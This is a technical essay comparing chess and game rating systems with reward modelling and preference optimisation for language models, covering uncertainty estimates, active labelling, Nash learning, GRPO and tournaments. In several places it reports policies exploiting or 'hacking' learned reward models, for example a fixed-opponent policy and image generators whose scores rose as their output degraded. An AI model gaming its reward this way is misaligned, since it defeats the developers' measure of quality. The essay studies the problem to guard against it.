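| 1700 | 300 | loss | 0.724 | 0.303 | −28.9 |

The rating falls by 36 points to 1464, and the RD falls from 200 to 151. The rating would have fallen by only 6 points under Elo's rule with K = 20, and by 4 under Glicko if the player's RD had started at 50.

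The two players in a game usually gain and lose different amounts. The 1400-rated opponent would lose fewer than 2 points if they played no other games that month, although the winner gained 47. Glickman explains why in *The glicko rating system*, a 1995 help file for the Free Internet Chess Server. Beating a precisely rated player is informative about the winner, but losing to a player of uncertain strength reveals little about the loser. Ratings Central's *Examples of Point Changes* shows the same pattern for table tennis, where a player rated 1500 ± 50 gains 37 points by beating an opponent rated 2000 ± 50 but only 25 if the opponent is rated 2000 ± 200.

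This weakens the mechanism behind FIDE's deflation. In the earlier example, an established player rated 1500 faced an equally strong newcomer rated 1300. If their RDs were 50 and 200 respectively, the established player would lose an average of about 2.7 points a game instead of 5.2.

Between periods the RD grows, because a player's strength may have changed:

RD ← √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350, the RD of a new player.

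If a federation decides that an RD of 50 should grow to 350 after 100 idle months, c is 34.6. The RD then reaches 61 after one idle month and 120 after ten, while the rating does not change. Kaloumenos observes in *A brief comparison guide between the ELO and the Glicko rating systems* that active players in effect have a lower K than less active ones. With this c, the effective K settles at about 28 for someone who plays five games a month against equally rated opponents with low RDs, and at about 12 for someone who plays twenty.

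With a constant c, ratings adjust too slowly when a junior suddenly improves. Glicko-2 therefore raises the RD when results are inconsistent with the rating and lowers it again when they become consistent. Glickman's *Glicko-Boost* describes a simpler version, which raises the RD and recalculates the month's ratings if a player beats expectations by more than 1.96 standard errors. In an invented tournament, a player rated 2075 scores 5½ points from six games against opponents rated 2250 to 2300. Raising the player's initial RD from 120 to 153 makes the new rating 2330 instead of 2265.

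### TrueSkill's cautious ranking

Microsoft developed TrueSkill for online games, including games between teams. It represents each player's skill as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. New players start with μ = 25 and σ = 8.3. In a two-player game without draws, the winner's mean rises by

(σ_w²/c) × φ(t)/Φ(t), where t = (μ_w − μ_l)/c and c² = σ_w² + σ_l² + 2β².

Here w and l stand for the winner and loser, β is the random variation in one performance, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. The c in this formula is unrelated to the c in Glicko. As in Glicko, the winner's mean moves further when the winner's skill is uncertain. If one newcomer beats another, their means become 29.2 and 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to 7.2.

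TrueSkill leaderboards traditionally rank players by μ − 3σ. If the bell curve is right, a player's skill has only about a 0.1% chance of being below this score. Newcomers start at 0, and after two of them play their first game, the winner has a score of 7.6 and the loser −0.8. A player with μ = 33 and σ = 5 scores 18, and so ranks below one with μ = 30 and σ = 2, who scores 24. This method keeps lucky newcomers off the top of the list, but it also lets players climb just by playing more.

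TrueSkill adds a little variance before each game, and Glicko increases RD between rating periods, because a player's skill can change. Otherwise the system would average the player's old and new results, and σ would keep shrinking around an outdated estimate. *Allowing the skills to vary* demonstrates this problem in a simulated pool of 100 players, where one player improves in steps but the model assumes that skill is fixed.

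### Running updates or a fresh fit

Kaloumenos, a member of FIDE's Qualification Commission, also lists practical objections to Glicko. Players can't work out their new ratings by hand, and the calculation needs all of a period's games at once, so late tournament reports cause problems. FIDE still uses Elo's rule, with K-factors of 40, 20 and 10 as a rough substitute for an RD. In Glicko, these correspond to RDs of about 83, 59 and 42. Juniors keep a K of 40 through the year they turn 18, as long as their ratings stay below 2300. K doesn't depend on inactivity, so a player who returns after ten years has the same K as before.

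FIDE also lowers K when a player's K multiplied by the number of games in a month would exceed 700. The monthly calculation uses the player's rating at the start of the month for every game, so a large K can push the new rating past the player's actual strength. A junior who is underrated by 100 points scores about 0.14 more than expected in each game against opponents of the same rating. Over 25 games, K = 40 would add 140 points. The cap reduces K to 28, which adds 98.

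The US Chess system is closer to Glicko, though it doesn't publish a rating deviation. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) gives K as 800/(N′ + m) for most established players, where m is the number of games in the event and N′ is an effective number of earlier games. N′ never exceeds 50 and is lower for weaker players, whose ratings are less reliable. A 1700-rated player with 30 earlier games has an N′ of 20, and so a K of about 33 in a four-game event. In February 2024 the ratings committee proposed also calculating each player's rating variability, and Glickman's page *US Chess Ratings* lists the proposal as under review. The correspondence chess federation ICCF (2025) already uses an extension of Glicko.

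A running update gives the latest results the most weight. This makes sense for a player whose strength changes, but not for a fixed AI model, whose score then depends on the arbitrary order of its games. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two language models and replayed the same results in different orders. When one model won at least 60% of games, its rating lead was stable. Near 50%, a single ordering could put the wrong model ahead, especially with a large K. The researchers recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 orderings.

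A model that wins 51% of its comparisons with another has a true Elo lead of 7 points. With K = 32, however, the difference between their ratings is typically off by about 75 points even after the ratings settle, so the weaker model finishes ahead nearly half the time. Fitting all 1,000 results at once removes the effect of order but leaves a standard error of about 11 points, which is still too large to determine which model is better.

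Averaging over orderings has the same limitation, and its error bars can be misleading. In one simulation, model A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With K = 1, the average over 100 orderings put C 19 points above B, with standard errors of about half a point that measured only the effect of reshuffling. Boubdir and colleagues suggest that with K = 1 the ratings moved too slowly to reach their proper values. With K = 16, the models were ranked in the right order.

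When Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, it updated Elo ratings one vote at a time. That December it switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all votes together, with a confidence interval for each score. The intervals cover sampling error but not the bias from a developer testing many versions and publishing only the best.

Training a reward model in one pass over the data also updates it incrementally. Developers usually reduce the step size towards zero during the pass, much as FIDE reduces K for established players, so the final weights depend less on the last few comparisons. When new comparisons arrive, developers can continue training the old model or train a new one on all the data. Continuing takes less compute but gives more weight to recent data, which helps only if the older data are less relevant.

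### Uncertainty estimates for reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods that give each response both a reward r and an uncertainty u. A developer can use these to form the interval r ± βu, where β scales the width and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

An ensemble of heads consists of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model. They all receive the same embedding, the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, but start from different random weights. Their average score is r and the standard deviation of their scores is u. One penalty keeps each head close to its starting weights, which preserves differences between the heads. Another centres their scores on zero, because heads whose scores differed only by a constant would make identical predictions but produce a large u.

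A LoRA ensemble instead trains eight sets of small additional weights that alter the language model's layers, so its members can also differ in how they represent the text. A third method starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward depends on how much more probable a response is under the trained policy than under the initial one. Dropout then switches off random parts of the embedding 20 times, and u is the standard deviation of the 20 resulting rewards.

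The Bayesian last layer most resembles Glicko. Its score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, r = θᵀz, with a bell curve over the possible weights θ in place of a single value for each. The uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over all training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the winner and loser, and p is the predicted probability of the verdict. H corresponds to Glicko's 1/RD². The term λI is the information available before any comparisons and corresponds to a newcomer's RD of 350, while p(1 − p) corresponds to Glicko's E(1 − E). But each comparison adds information only about the features in which its two responses differ. If no training pair differed in the accuracy of its legal citations, u would stay high along that direction no matter how large the data set was. *RewardUQ* omits the p(1 − p) weights to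 save computation, so it treats one-sided and even comparisons as equally informative.

*RewardUQ* tunes the methods on a data set of about 62,000 comparisons, also trains them on sets of 77,000 and 273,000, and tests them on RewardBench. Some start from general Qwen 3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. A prediction counts as confident when the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If a is the share of correct predictions, t the share that are confident and correct, and f the share that are confident and wrong, the main measure is

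t / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − f / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

With 80% correct predictions, 50% confident and correct, and 4% confident and wrong, the result is 0.48.

The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both trained on the 62,000-comparison set. Both depend on a frozen embedding, so they benefited greatly from starting with a Skywork model. With a general language model, the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method did better. Gains diminished as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

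In *RewardUQ*, predicted probabilities were typically within 0.10 of the observed rates, and the error of the bounds was usually below 0.04. The bound error is weak evidence because it counts only bounds that are too narrow, so extremely wide intervals would score perfectly. The paper doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better policies or reduce the number of labels needed.

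The overlap rule also doesn't account for errors that two responses share. Suppose three heads give one response scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Each response has a u of 1, so the intervals overlap heavily, yet every head scores the first response 0.5 higher. To compare the two responses, a developer should use the standard deviation of the score difference across heads, which is zero here.

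### The cost of cautious scores

Lower-bound scoring, like TrueSkill's cautious skill estimates, subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty. It trains the policy on r − βu instead of r, where r is the estimated reward and u is its uncertainty. Suppose a familiar response has r = 2.0 and u = 0.2, while an unusual one has r = 2.6 and u = 0.8. The two tie when β = 1. When β = 2, the familiar response scores 1.6 and the unusual one 1.0.

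If the estimates of r and u were exactly right, choosing the higher r would give better results on average, and caution would only reduce reward. Caution can help because training pushes a policy toward high scores, and the highest scores often belong to responses that the reward model overrates. If u tracks the actual errors, the largest overestimates tend to occur where u is large.

A TrueSkill player can reduce the penalty for uncertainty by playing more games. But nobody compares an unusual response with anything during a round of policy training, so its penalty stays. The policy also learns to write such responses less often, which makes them less likely to appear in the next batch of comparisons, so a good but unfamiliar kind of answer can disappear.

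Developers must also choose β separately for each method, because the same value of u can represent different amounts of uncertainty in different methods. *RewardUQ* uses β = 2 for the heads and for dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. Heads that share one frozen model add little computation, but an eight-member LoRA ensemble needs about eight passes through the language model for each response.

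### Choosing the next comparisons

Uncertainty can also guide which pairs to send to judges. In Glicko, the most informative opponent is a precisely rated player of equal strength. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) similarly selects pairs whose predicted rewards are nearly tied. It also proves a problem-dependent bound on the number of labels needed.

But a reward model can predict 50% for two quite different reasons. It may have good evidence that judges are evenly split, or it may have almost no evidence. An ensemble can separate the cases. If every member predicts 50%, a new verdict favours none of them over the others. If half the members predict 10% and the other half predict 90%, one verdict is strong evidence about which half is right. The expected information from a label is

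entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions,

which is 0 bits in the first case and 0.53 bits in the second.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) introduces two selection methods that favour pairs with large predicted quality gaps rather than near ties, building on findings that pairs with large gaps are good for training policies. This fits the earlier calculation that, when responses share features, the most informative comparison is one the better response wins about 92% of the time. Near ties are more useful when the aim is to order every pair correctly, though mistakes on those pairs usually matter least.

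The measured savings in labels vary widely. Melikidze and colleagues matched or beat fixed data sets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. In 2024 Luckeciano Melo and colleagues needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two sets of human preferences. Choosing by uncertainty alone kept selecting near-duplicates, so their method also spreads its choices across different prompts. But Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons with an ensemble was no better than random choice. One-sixth is therefore a best case, and developers should test against a random baseline of the same size before counting on any saving.

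Choosing pairs by uncertainty also changes the selection distribution, and with it the fitted scores if preferences aren't additive.

### Errors that the uncertainty estimate misses

Glicko's RD grows while a player is inactive because the player's skill may have changed. A response doesn't change, so an old comparison remains good evidence about it as long as judges keep the same standards. In reward learning, uncertainty grows when the policy begins to produce responses unlike those in the training data, even if the data are recent. The FICS help file says that c should be chosen to make the system's predictions as accurate as possible. A developer can calibrate u similarly by collecting a few hundred comparisons at several stages of policy training and measuring how quickly the reward model's errors grow.

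Ensembles may fail this check because their members make the same mistakes. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation s and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The spread between members is then only √(1 − ρ) × s. If ρ is 0.8, the spread is 45% of the typical error, and averaging any number of members still leaves at least 89% of that error. Adding heads makes the estimate of the spread more precise but can't reveal an error that all of them share because of the frozen embedding.

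Gleave and Irving found that their ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its errors. They suspected that the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately, although the policy could still exploit even those ensembles. Separate pretraining takes far more compute than adding heads.

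Developers should treat disagreement among judges differently from ignorance. If 1,000 judges split evenly between two responses, the win rate is 50% with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The developer knows precisely how opinion is divided, and more labels won't produce a consensus. *RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one true reward and attributes the remaining randomness to individual verdicts, so its u is meant to measure only ignorance.

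Other methods represent disagreement by giving each response a bell curve of rewards. A single win rate isn't enough to determine both the mean and the width of these curves. A reward gap of 0.58 with no spread predicts a 64% win rate, but so does a gap of 1 between the means if each reward has a standard deviation of about 1.6. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains models to predict both the mean and the width. Its four data sets have several annotations per comparison, which show how divided the judges are on each pair.

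*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards where annotators disagree, to keep a policy from optimising too hard in ambiguous cases. This is sensible if people disagree because the task is unclear. On a contested question, however, the discount also applies to answers that are already known to divide people, so a policy may learn to avoid the subject or give bland answers. The discount doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, whereas a penalty for having too little data would.

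### When judges and policies change

If judges' standards drift, old comparisons become less reliable. US Chess applies a simple discount to old evidence when it uses a player's rating in one system as a starting point in another. In an example by Glickman and Doan, a new over-the-board rating counts as 10 games of evidence, but after nearly two and a half years it counts as about 6. A developer could reduce the weight of old comparisons in the same way, but this wastes good data if the judges' standards haven't changed. The developer can check whether the discount is justified using the same repeated pairs that detect drift on a fixed panel.

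Gradual discounting also suits human judges better than language-model judges, whose standards may change overnight when a developer replaces one version with another. The developer can have both versions label the same sample and keep the old labels for the kinds of prompt on which the two versions agree.

A reward model needs new comparisons as the policy changes. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with judgments of the latest policies' responses. To test whether the benefit came only from having more data, they trained one reward model on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from early and later stages. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model. The later responses were also better, so the gain could come from comparing stronger responses as well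 as from comparing responses closer to what the policy now writes.

Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and reported that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on responses from the latest policy. In 2024, Shangmin Guo and colleagues had a language model judge new pairs of responses throughout training, using methods such as DPO that learn directly from comparisons. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policies to those the same methods produced from a fixed data set.

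A developer with a limited budget can choose most new pairs from those the reward model is least certain about, but should draw some at random from the current policy's responses. The uncertain pairs are harder than average, so testing on them alone would make the reward model look less accurate than it is, and would not reveal the mistakes it makes with confidence.

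## Choosing between average score and win rate as the training objective

A developer with an up-to-date reward model still has to decide what the policy should maximise. Standard RLHF maximises the average score, and the alternative is the win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the policy's response to another policy's. These goals can conflict even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

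### A higher average that loses more often

Munos and colleagues construct an example with a weak, a middling and a strong response, whose true rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9 (0, 120 and 382 Elo points). Suppose the policy must write the weak response twice as often as the strong one. A policy that writes the weak response two-thirds of the time and the strong one a third of the time has an average reward of ⅓ × log 9, or 0.73. A policy that always writes the middling response averages log 2, or 0.69.

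The mixed policy has the higher average, but it loses more often than it wins. The middling response beats the weak one with probability 2/3 and the strong one with probability 2/11, so the steady policy wins with probability

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99.

The strong response's large lead raises the mixed policy's average substantially, but it counts as at most one win in any single comparison. The conflict can also be wider than 50/99. If the rewards are 0, log 4 and log 99, the steady policy averages 1.39 and the mixed policy 1.53, yet the steady policy wins 55% of the time.

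Without the constraint, both objectives favour the strong response. Munos and colleagues point out that a KL penalty can act as a similar but softer constraint if the starting model writes the weak response twice as often as the strong one.

The better objective depends on whether the sizes of the score gaps are reliable. Suppose a new policy is slightly better than the old one on 90% of prompts, where it wins 60% of comparisons, but gives dangerous answers on the other 10%, where it always loses. Its win rate is 54%, yet the old policy has the higher average score if each dangerous answer scores more than 3.65 units below the old policy's answer. The average is the safer guide in this case. But a reward model's widest gaps can also come from one-sided results or overfitting, and then using win rate limits the harm they do.

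### The game and its equilibrium

A win rate is measured against an opponent, so a policy trained to beat one fixed opponent may lose to others. Munos and colleagues therefore define Nash learning from human feedback as a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies respond to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better response. Each player's payoff is the probability of winning, so the payoffs always sum to 1. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policies while the other player's policy stays the same. The minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

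If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy writes only that response. In the earlier example where A narrowly beats B and C but B beats C by a wide margin, it writes only A, although a Bradley-Terry reward model would score B highest. In the earlier cycle (A over B 70%, B over C 70%, C over A 60%), every response loses to another. The equilibrium policy therefore writes A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and any opponent wins exactly half the time against it. So training doesn't push the policy to rotate from one response to the next, as it does when developers keep refitting a scalar reward model.

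With a KL penalty of strength τ, the equilibrium is unique and satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) × e^(P(y beats π)/τ),

where μ is the starting model. RLHF's best policy has the same form, with the reward in place of the win rate and β in place of τ. The difference matters most for one-sided preferences. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often. The table shows how often each trained policy writes the response that judges prefer, with penalties chosen so that the policies agree on near ties.

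| Judges who prefer it | Average reward, β = 1 | Win rate, τ = ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 99% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 88% |

Rewards grow without limit as judges approach unanimity, while a win rate cannot exceed 1. The win-rate policy here still has a 12% chance of writing a response that almost everyone rejects. Lowering τ to 0.05 nearly eliminates that response, but the policy then writes the 60% favourite 88% of the time.

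### Nash-MD step by step

Finding the equilibrium takes repeated steps, because the best policy depends on the opponent and the opponent is the policy itself. A policy that simply trains against its current self may circle around the equilibrium. The average of its past versions does converge, but storing and running many versions of a language model is expensive. Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues base on an optimisation method called mirror descent, avoids this. Each round has three steps:

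1. Mix the current policy π with the starting model, so that the mixture writes y with probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
2. Find the probability that each response beats one drawn from the mixture.
3. Make the new policy proportional to the mixture's probability for each response times e^(η × win probability).

Munos and colleagues prove that, if the step size shrinks suitably, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds. With τ = 0.1, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds.

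A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical version samples one response from the current policy and another from the mixture. A pairwise preference model estimates the probability that the first response beats the second. The reward is that probability minus one half, minus the KL penalty. The convergence proof does not cover this version.

### Three groups of judges

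Munos and colleagues also use the game to show how the two goals treat divided opinion. In their example, one group of people prefers response Y to X, another prefers X to Z, and a third prefers Z to Y. Each group is indifferent when comparing the other pairs. The table applies their formulas to two nearly identical populations, assuming that judges compare all pairs equally often.

| Group sizes | Highest reward | Equilibrium shares of X, Y and Z |
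|---|---|---|
| 32%, 34%, 34% | X | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | Y | 33%, 33%, 34% |

A policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty writes only X for the first population and only Y for the second. It switches completely between X and Y when the first group grows past a third of the population, while the equilibrium shares move by one or two percentage points.

A KL penalty softens the switch. The rewards for the first population differ by less than 0.03, so with β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes all three responses equally often, RLHF writes X 38% of the time, Z 33% and Y 29%. RLHF therefore risks a complete switch only when the penalty is weak compared with the gaps between rewards. The equilibrium also doesn't give people the responses they prefer, because it draws a response at random, so members of the first group receive X as often as Y.

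### A test on summaries

Munos and colleagues tried Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model of the same size on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model was slightly more accurate on test data, at about 78% versus 76%. They then trained policies for 10,000 steps and had a larger language model, PaLM 2, compare the policies' summaries. The table shows the win rates against the RLHF policy for policies trained against different opponents.

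| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (starting model only) | 14.8% |

The last row confirms that a fixed opponent is a poor choice. The policy in that row was trained only to beat the starting model, yet it did so less often than the RLHF policy (94.3% of the time versus 99.0%). Munos and colleagues suspect that the fixed-opponent policy learned to exploit the preference model.

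The 59.8% win rate is weaker evidence for training toward the equilibrium. It comes from the best of several settings, and win rates fall and rise again between neighbouring settings by more than the sampling error of about 2.3 points. The two approaches also used different learned models and separately tuned penalties. Munos and colleagues say they meant to show how the method works, and that the experiment does not establish which approach is better.

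### Win rates among a policy's own responses

Later methods mostly keep self-play and simplify the training. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, study identity preference optimisation (IPO), which learns directly from labelled pairs. For each pair, IPO moves the policy's log-odds of writing the winner rather than the loser towards a value 1/(2τ) above the starting model's.

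On a fixed data set, IPO maximises the win rate against the policy that generated the data. Calandriello and colleagues prove that when the current policy generates both responses, IPO's solution is the equilibrium of the penalised game, and its average training step equals a step of self-play. The same change does not turn DPO into a method for finding the equilibrium. If Bradley-Terry holds, RLHF's solution is still a solution of DPO on fresh pairs. Developers who switch to fresh comparisons therefore still have to choose between average score and win rate, which they do by choosing the loss.

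Many developers may already be using something close to a win rate. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes as a standard part of post-training, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. The original form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in a group of two, the higher reward always becomes +1 and the lower −1, however far apart they were. Training then maximises the probability of having the higher reward. In very large groups, it maximises the average reward divided by its standard deviation, so the objective depends on the group size. Without the division, the reward part of the objective is the same as RLHF's.

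When scores are close, dividing by their standard deviation exaggerates the differences between them. Rewards of 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804 lead to the same update as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that this is why some image generators' scores kept rising while their pictures became unnaturally dark or oversaturated. They replace each image's score with its win rate against the other images in its group, according to a pairwise model. They report less reward exploitation and a 5.84% overall improvement on their own benchmark.

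Wang and colleagues' explanation is incomplete, because they divide the win rates by their standard deviation too. Four nearly identical images with a consistent ranking get win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so they produce the same update as four very different ones. Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. If one response in a group of eight scores far above seven equal ones, its normalised reward is 2.65. With win rates, the top response in a strict ranking of eight gets only 1.53. The pairwise model may also be better at judging close pairs.

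### Tournaments and their costs

Comparing every pair is slow, so some developers borrow formats from sport. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, trained travel-planning agents on groups of eight attempts, turning each attempt's final rank into its reward. They compared five formats:

- In the anchor format, every attempt meets one reference attempt, which the policy writes by always taking the most probable next token.
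- In a Swiss tournament, as in chess, attempts with equal records meet over a few rounds.
- In double elimination, an attempt drops out after two losses.
- A seeded knockout uses the anchor format to seed the draw, so that the best attempts don't meet early.
- In a round robin, everyone meets everyone.

The last column shows how often the trained agent beat a reference agent. Supervised training alone gave 16.4%.

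| Format | Comparisons, 8 attempts | Comparisons, 64 attempts | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 63 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 192 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 126 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 126 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 2,016 | 32.9% |

The judge reads each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. With 250 test tasks, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the seeded knockout may be anywhere from slightly better to clearly worse than the round robin. All five formats clearly outperformed supervised training.

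In the main experiment, the tournament-trained agent won 41.8% of travel comparisons, against 16.4% for GRPO with separate scores. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of comparing attempts, because the tournament judge also read the agents' reasoning and tool use, while the scoring judge saw only final answers. The gap was smaller on ordinary writing tasks, which involve no tools, at 80.3 points against 73.6. A prompted language model produced the scores in both cases, so neither result shows how a reward model trained on comparisons would have done.

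Swiss tournaments look better when the competitors are whole models. In *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks nine models by their jokes, two judges' rankings had an average correlation of 0.861 with 12 of the 36 pairs per prompt, and 0.889 with all 36. *WATERFALL* (2026) found the same top three training checkpoints with a Swiss tournament costing $8.48 as with a round robin costing $15.40. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* also reports nearly identical performance for a Swiss-style format and a round robin. A model's rank averages over many prompts, but a response in training plays only about three games, so one wrong verdict can change its reward considerably.

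*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a judge that compares two responses at a time. A knockout tournament is enough to pick the best response, while Elo ratings from a round robin, or from a sample of its pairs, can serve as rewards in RLHF.

### The case for scalar scores

To rate 64 responses, a scalar reward model needs 64 passes, while a round robin needs 2,016 comparisons. The scalar model also has no position bias. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of image generation, found that one pairwise judge, Qwen3.5-9B, gave inconsistent judgments on 54.7% of pairs when the order was reversed, even though its accuracy was similar in both orders. The paper uses comparisons to train its reward model but separate scores to train the policy. *IRPM* (2026) also combines comparisons with separate scores. Its model writes a critique and a score for one response at a time, and learns by comparing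 several sampled scores for the preferred response with several for the rejected one.

Developers can also reuse anchored scores to filter data or track progress. Win rates within a group always average one half, so they can't show progress.

Developers can still use scalar scores when they train for win rate. They can estimate the win rate by averaging a Bradley-Terry model's predicted win probabilities over a set of responses, which takes almost no extra computation. Huang and colleagues tested this combination with self-play preference optimisation, which multiplies each response's probability by e^(η × win rate) in every round. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by a language model, a 9-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 38.4% to 48.8% with Bradley-Terry predictions. It reached 52.2% when they used their hybrid model and introduced its cyclic part gradually.

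About three-quarters of the gain therefore needed no cyclic component. This result and the hybrid model's small advantage on RewardBench 2 favour scalar scores as the default where cycles are rare. A developer worried about outlying scores can try the win-rate objective first and switch to a pairwise model only if repeated labels reveal real cycles.

### What an equilibrium leaves open

The equilibrium policy is guaranteed to win at least half the time only when the preference model that defines the game is the judge. If that model favours long answers, the policy will too. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a pairwise model trained on limited data may be less accurate where that data contains few comparisons.

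The equilibrium also depends on how many people prefer a response, but not on how strongly they prefer it. If 51% of judges mildly prefer one response and 49% find it offensive, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty produces that response every time. The developer still has to decide whose preferences to count and whether some harms should rule out a response regardless of the vote.

The equilibrium also depends on the set of competing responses, but exact copies affect it less than they affect scalar rewards. Suppose the developer adds a copy of C to the cycle of A, B and C and compares all pairs equally often. The Bradley-Terry favourite changes from A to B, because B gains a second opponent that it usually beats. At the equilibrium, the two copies split C's 40%. A new response that beats all three would receive 100% at the equilibrium, but training will find it only if the policy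 generates it often enough.

In a tournament, the result also depends on the draw. In a knockout among A, B and C, one response gets a bye to the final. A wins the tournament 61% of the time when it gets the bye, B 54% and C 51%, so whichever response gets the bye is the most likely winner. Random draws even this out over many groups, but a fixed seeding rule favours responses that do well against the anchor.

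## Guarding against manipulation by players, developers and judges

Chess players can't choose their opponents within a tournament, but they can choose which tournaments to enter. This choice is harmful only when the rating formula predicts some pairings incorrectly. A player can then gain points without playing any better by seeking out opponents against whom the formula underestimates the player's score.

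### Easy points in chess

FIDE's 400-point rule treats any rating difference above 400 points as 400. This caps the favourite's expected score at 0.92, so a grandmaster with a K-factor of 10 gains at least 0.8 points for beating anyone. In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, entered the Louisiana and Iowa state championships and won all 11 of his rated games against players rated 2250 or lower. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that the wins earned him nine points and brought him level with his career-best rating of 2816.

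Nakamura's nine-point gain was a by-product of playing the 40 classical games he needed to be eligible for the one rating-based place in the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which selects the world champion's challenger. FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said that Nakamura had triggered a closer look, according to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025). FIDE found at least five more players of that level who regularly entered events full of very weak opponents. Nakamura kept his nine points, but since 1 October 2025 FIDE has used the full rating difference for players rated 2650 or higher, about 70 people.

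In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, Friedel (2025) gives Sonas's estimate of the effect. In 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 96.5% against opponents rated below 2000, or about 12.5 points in every 13 games. A favourite with that score gains 5 rating points under the old rule, which sets the expected score at about 12, and loses 5 under the new one, which sets it at 13. Sonas would have preferred a limit of 500 or 600 points. The table shows the same calculation for all four options.

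| Largest difference counted | Expected result per game | Rating change after 12.5 out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 0.92 | +5.4 |
| 500 points | 0.96 | +0.2 |
| 600 points | 0.98 | −2.4 |
| No limit | 1.00 | −5.0 |

With a 500-point limit, these games would be worth almost nothing to a typical favourite, who would have no reason to seek or avoid them. FIDE instead replaced an expected score that was too low with one that is too high. It also created a jump at 2650, because a player rated 2649 still gains about five points from a result that makes a player rated 2650 lose about five.

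TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* that Sutovsky acknowledged nobody had simulated the change. The new rule also kept the quota, which was the reason Nakamura had gone to Iowa. In 2022 Ding Liren had played 26 games in a month, in events that the Chinese federation organised, to meet an earlier version of the quota. The grandmaster David Howell proposed a narrower remedy, a minimum average rating for opponents in games that count towards qualification. FIDE has since gone further and removed the rating place from the next Candidates, according to ChessBase's *Qualification paths for 2028 Candidates* (2026).

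In rapid and blitz chess, FIDE (2024) stopped rating games between players at least 600 points apart if either is rated above 2600. Its software failed to apply the rule for months. When FIDE finally applied it, Oleksandr Bortnyk, one of the world's best blitz players, lost points. He denied having farmed them and said there are few other tournaments to play in, which may well be true. Results alone don't show whether a player went looking for weak opponents or had no others nearby, so it's safer to correct the expected results than to judge motives.

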